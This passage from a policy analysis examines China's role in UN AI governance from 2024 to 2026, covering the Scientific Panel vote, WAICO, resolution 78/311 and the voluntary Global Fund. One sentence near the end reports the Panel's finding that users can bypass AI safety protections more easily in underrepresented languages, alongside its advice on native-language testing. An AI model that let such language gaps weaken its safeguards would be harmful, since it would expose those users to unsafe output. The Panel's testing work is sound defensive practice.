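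The Assembly voted on the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 because the United States asked for a recorded vote. It appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The count does not include the other 72 member states. China voted in favour, as did Russia and most American allies, the Associated Press reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

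Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, objected that the Panel went well beyond what the UN was entitled and equipped to do. She said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Group had not wanted a formal selection committee to do this kind of work, and there was none, but UN officials did much of it.

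The resolution no longer included the word "closed", but the Assembly still voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia's state-owned Sberbank, so it abstained from the vote on all 40.

Two members of the Panel are Chinese, the most the resolution allows for any country. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and directs Zhejiang Lab, and Song Haitao, an AI expert who also works on policy. The United States and Germany also have two members each. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. China therefore has no special position on the Panel, and its two experts are not supposed to speak for their government.

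After the vote, China's representative asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China said more publicly about what the Panel should study than about how it should work.

### The first Dialogue

In January 2026, while the co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia were preparing the first Dialogue, the G77 again asked for "a strong intergovernmental foundation" so that states' priorities would be central to the Dialogue's outcomes. The resolution had already set most of the format.

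The inaugural UN Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In his speech, Ambassador Jia Guide redefined digital sovereignty and said that all parties should uphold the UN as the main channel and focus on capacity-building. He called China an "advocate, promoter, and pioneer" in AI capacity-building and ended by inviting everyone to China's conference in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026).

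Xinhua, the state news agency, reported afterwards in *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) that the Dialogue had "called for" such a system. This makes it sound as if states had adopted a declaration, but under the resolution, the formal product of the first session is the co-chairs' summary, which is not binding.

### A second organisation in Shanghai

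In July 2025, China issued the Action Plan naming the UN as the main channel and also proposed a new body outside the UN, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, 29 states reportedly signed its founding agreement. The chair's statement of the 2026 World AI Conference backed the agreement and described WAICO as the first intergovernmental AI organisation, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

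China says that WAICO and the Dialogue support each other. Ma told the launch meeting in New York that he looked forward to "mutual reinforcement" between them, and presented WAICO as an answer to calls from developing countries. The claim of mutual support is plausible because the Dialogue meets for two days a year and has no budget of its own for training or equipment, so an organisation with members and money could do work that the UN bodies cannot. The claim also fits the Fudan scholars' definition, under which a main channel needs other bodies to work with it.

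By contrast, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), from Brookings, another Washington think tank, describes China as having ambitions to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". There is some support for this in China's earlier statements, since in 2023 it backed talks on an international AI institution within the UN framework, and WAICO is outside it.

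Jiang and Jiang also give an argument for the rival reading, although they don't apply it to China. They warn that smaller groups such as the European Union, the OECD and the G7, which started earlier, coordinate faster and have more similar interests, can draw attention away from the UN, and that some members may then neglect or abandon its AI work. The same reasoning applies to WAICO, whose members could agree on rules among themselves and then present them to everyone else as the view of the developing world.

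The two July meetings give a rough idea of where China put its effort. Its ambassador in Geneva represented it at the meeting there, while Xi himself opened the Shanghai conference ten days later. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting* (2026) lists the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among the guests. The difference in representation is only weak evidence that China prefers its own organisation, because leaders usually give more time to events they host. But it suggests that China wants more than a seat in the UN's forum.

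So far, China's statements and votes fit the complementary reading, and nothing on record shows WAICO taking over a task from the Panel or the Dialogue. The rival reading is mostly a forecast, but a reasonable one, because China has far more influence over an organisation it founded than over a Panel on which it has two of 40 members. The 2027 talks on "common understandings" will be a better test. The UN will be acting as something like a main channel if China brings WAICO's proposals there and accepts changes to them, but not if WAICO's members settle rules and standards among themselves first and treat the UN talks as a formality.

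## China's capacity-building resolution and the compact's promises of help

Capacity-building was probably the easiest subject for China and the rest of the Group of 77 to agree on. When delegations first responded to the zero draft on 5 April 2024, Guatemala aligned itself with the Group but also supported freedom of expression and of the press, according to Digital Watch's transcript. China's later amendments would have weakened both freedoms. But Guatemala also wanted capacity-building to be a key element throughout the text, and China called help for developing countries a very important part of AI governance.

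Members could ask for training and computing power without first agreeing on how to govern speech or data. Capacity-building also suits China's unusual place in the bloc. China counts itself as a developing country, so it can join the others in asking rich countries for help while treating any help it gives as voluntary.

### The terms of technology transfer

The Group had found the conditions "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" unacceptable for technology transfer. Both favour the owner of the technology. The owner may refuse a voluntary transfer. Mutually agreed terms require the two sides to negotiate the price and the licence, and the owner usually has more bargaining power. A promise with both conditions therefore gives a poor country little more than it could already get as an ordinary customer.

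The Group also complained that these conditions went beyond the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan. The Agenda also sets the condition "as mutually agreed" for environmentally sound technologies, but unlike the compact, it promises developing countries favourable terms, including concessional ones.

There is a reasonable case for the condition, because companies own most AI technology and a government can't give away what it doesn't own. The United States had asked for intellectual property safeguards for much the same reason. But this argument only rules out forced transfer, and governments did not promise to pay for licences, which they could still have done.

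By Rev.3, the co-facilitators had removed "voluntary" from the passages on technology transfer but kept "on mutually agreed terms". That phrase qualifies technology transfer in four places in the adopted compact. The AI chapter does not mention technology transfer.

### Training, computing power, models and data

In the compact's AI chapter, states "encourage" partnerships to develop training programmes and widen access to computing power, open AI models and open training data. They promise to use existing UN and other mechanisms to build skills in high-performance computing, and to promote cooperation, including among developing countries, on good data sets and affordable computing. No country takes on a specific task, and the chapter sets no amounts or deadlines for this help. These paragraphs barely changed after Rev.3.

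The compact's definition of digital public goods, which include open AI models, did change. States commit to develop and maintain such models by 2030. Rev.3 defined digital public goods as ones "that can be freely used and adapted". The adopted text says they must comply with privacy and other laws and "do no harm". This guards against misuse, but the definition no longer spells out the freedom to adapt a model, a freedom that matters a great deal to a country that can't afford to build its own.

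Rev.3 included a target to increase financing for sustainable development data by 50 percent. In the adopted text, states promise only to "scale up predictable financing", but they kept a separate target for 50 percent more data to monitor the Sustainable Development Goals.

### The Global Fund

The zero draft's most concrete offer was a Global Fund for AI and emerging technologies, open to public, private and philanthropic contributions, with a target of $100 million. At the April meeting Romania named it as a topic for discussion, but neither China nor the Group mentioned it. Later drafts dropped the figure, and in Rev.3 states only invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options".

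The adopted text is a little stronger than Rev.3. States "request" the options instead of inviting them, and the Secretary-General must take into account a proposal for a Global Fund on AI from his High-level Advisory Body, a group of outside experts. This put the fund back in the text by name. But states also inserted the word "voluntary", so no government has to contribute to it.

Guterres delivered his proposals in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He suggested starting the fund with $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the zero draft's target. It would focus on the countries with the least capacity and try to bring a group of them up to a basic minimum within two to four years. That minimum consists of skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and some international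 cooperation.

Most of the money would come from governments and philanthropies. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions. Other options include bonds backed by donors' future payments, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity.

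In February 2026, seventeen months after states adopted the compact, Guterres was still appealing for money for the fund. *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits all* (UN News, 2026) reported that he set a target of $3 billion at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In the United Nations text of the speech, he called this less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. There seems to be no public record of the fund paying for anything since then.

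### From China's draft to resolution 78/311

In spring 2024, alongside the compact negotiations, China circulated its own draft General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building. As the sponsor, it wrote the drafts, which gave it more control than it had over the compact. China had hoped for a decision in May, but talks on the resolution lasted until the end of June.

The table compares Devex's account of the draft it saw in May with the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), adopted on 1 July as resolution 78/311.

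| Subject | China's draft, May 2024 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | "Sovereign equality" and "non-interference in internal affairs"; AI companies to respect other states' sovereignty and laws | None of this; general references to the UN Charter |
| Sanctions | "Deep concern" about unilateral coercive measures; states to refrain from trade and financial measures that could hinder AI | Concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the Charter could hinder AI |
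| Human rights | No mention | Five mentions, two of them in the titles of earlier documents |
| The UN's role | Central in shaping a framework for AI capacity-building | "Important" in AI capacity-building; "central and coordinating" in development cooperation generally |
| Open-source AI | Scale up its use and share the technology | Consider benefits and risks when scaling up its use |
| Help for poorer countries | More investment from wealthy countries | More financing, training and technical assistance, all as encouragement |

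American and European delegations had called the draft "unbalanced" because it neglected human rights. China conceded this point and nearly everything else that made the text distinctively Chinese, but kept the subject of capacity-building and the list of ways to help. It also accepted technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that appears twice in the resolution. Three months earlier, China had aligned itself with a statement that called this condition unacceptable.

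The new wording on sanctions let both China and the United States claim they had conceded nothing. China regards unilateral coercive measures as contrary to international law, so it can read the sentence as a criticism of them. The United States can read it as not applying to its export controls, which it regards as lawful.

The resolution's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI was also immediately useful to China. On the day of adoption, Ambassador Fu Cong criticised a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips, and said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The compact's similar clause had by then become a promise about small firms, so the resolution gave China a better text to quote.

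Fu introduced the resolution on behalf of 19 countries after four rounds of consultations, according to the UN General Assembly's official record, *97th plenary meeting* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote. More than 140 countries sponsored it, including the United States, which suggests the subject had broad appeal, but many of them might not have signed the May draft.

The resolution provides no money. It asks the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the challenges that developing countries face.

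### The American resolution and the complaint about prejudging

The United States' resolution, 78/265, came before China's and passed by consensus on 21 March 2024 with 123 co-sponsors, including China. The draft text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also resolves to bridge AI divides and asks for funding, training and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. The State Department could therefore tell Devex that the United States had already dealt with capacity-building.

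The American text is much more demanding about how AI works and what governments do with it. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that can't operate in compliance with international human rights law. It also encourages 17 kinds of measures, including testing before release, incident reporting, privacy protection and labels for AI-generated content. China's resolution has no comparable list. Its few references to human rights are general, and it does not call on states to stop using any AI system.

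The two resolutions irritated many other delegations. Devex reported that these delegations thought the two biggest powers were trying to impose their own visions and were in effect prejudging the compact before all 193 members had finished negotiating it. In closed talks in May, China replied that its text was meant to complement the compact, not undermine it. After China's resolution was adopted in July, Fu also called the two resolutions complementary and described the American one as "more general".

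The complaint was partly right, but it fits the American resolution from March better than the Chinese one. The compact repeats the American resolution's list of 11 stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning", in the same order. China's resolution contains the same list, but it came three months later. The compact's sentence on linguistic diversity also closely follows the American text, which the French-speaking countries had asked the co-facilitators to build on. Nothing in the compact's capacity-building paragraphs clearly derives from China's resolution, which only "looks forward to" the compact's discussions on the subject.

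Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) described the resolution as the latest move in a "tug of war" between Beijing and Washington. ABC News emphasised that the two had cooperated. Both descriptions are fair, since each government wanted credit for leading but also sponsored the other's text. Zambia, whose ambassador was co-facilitating the compact, was an early sponsor of both resolutions, so its support for China's text is not evidence of bias.

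### What China announced and what it delivered

In late September 2024, soon after the compact's adoption, China and Zambia hosted a meeting on AI capacity-building in New York, recorded in UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. China presented its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All there, and promised in it to hold ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In December, China and Zambia launched a Group of Friends on the subject, an informal club of UN missions that meets to promote a cause and normally has no budget.

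Guterres then called for a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, and in New Delhi he welcomed states' response. The network, which links training and research centres, began work in July 2026. The idea has a precedent in resolution 78/311, which encourages states to set up joint laboratories and capacity-building centres. But the network is a UN initiative, so its work should not count as Chinese aid.

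China's announcements are much easier to document than their results. A plan, a meeting, a club and a network can all lead to help, but none of them directly provides equipment. The ten programmes are the easiest part of China's offer to check, though even a full count would not show how many people attended or what they could do afterwards. There seems to be no public total for the equipment or money China has supplied under the plan.

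Other governments share this problem. In his 2025 report, Guterres noted that governments had announced several large AI funds without saying clearly where the money would come from. One example was a planned $60 billion fund for Africa. He calculated that even if it covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements.

The Panel addressed measurement in November 2026. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from the UN's innovation network, summarises the Panel's view that computing power, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story". Systems that work well in English often do worse in underrepresented languages, and in some of these languages users can get round safety protections more easily. The Panel suggests that countries test systems in their own languages with help from native speakers. A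 course on how to use a model would meet that need only if it also taught people how to test one.

### Real need, and China's interest in meeting it

Many countries need help building AI capacity. According to Guterres's report, 59 percent of UN member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024. Private investors have little reason to lend to the poorest countries because the returns are too low. Fernando Marani of New York University told Devex that China's message was "music to the ears of the global south".

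Marani also thought that China wanted a platform to advance its own interests, and needed to champion developing countries to get one. China could gain commercially too, since officials and engineers who learn on Chinese systems may later buy them. A government that has accepted Chinese training may be slower to side with Washington in a dispute over suppliers. Devex noted that China's call for technology sharing also reflects its frustration with the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

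This account of China's motives is plausible, but so far it rests more on inference than on evidence of what recipients bought or how they voted afterwards. Even if it is right, the help isn't necessarily bad for recipients. American and European aid often serves the donor's exporters too, and a country with no AI strategy may reasonably accept training from anyone who offers it. The donor's motives matter less to the recipient than whether it can still choose other suppliers.

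Besides training, developing countries were asking in September 2026 for a larger part in writing the rules on AI, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). China supports that demand, but it decides for itself whom to train and in what. Under Guterres's plan for the Global Fund, donors would share such decisions with UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, so a large Chinese contribution to the fund would be better evidence of generosity than another training programme in China.
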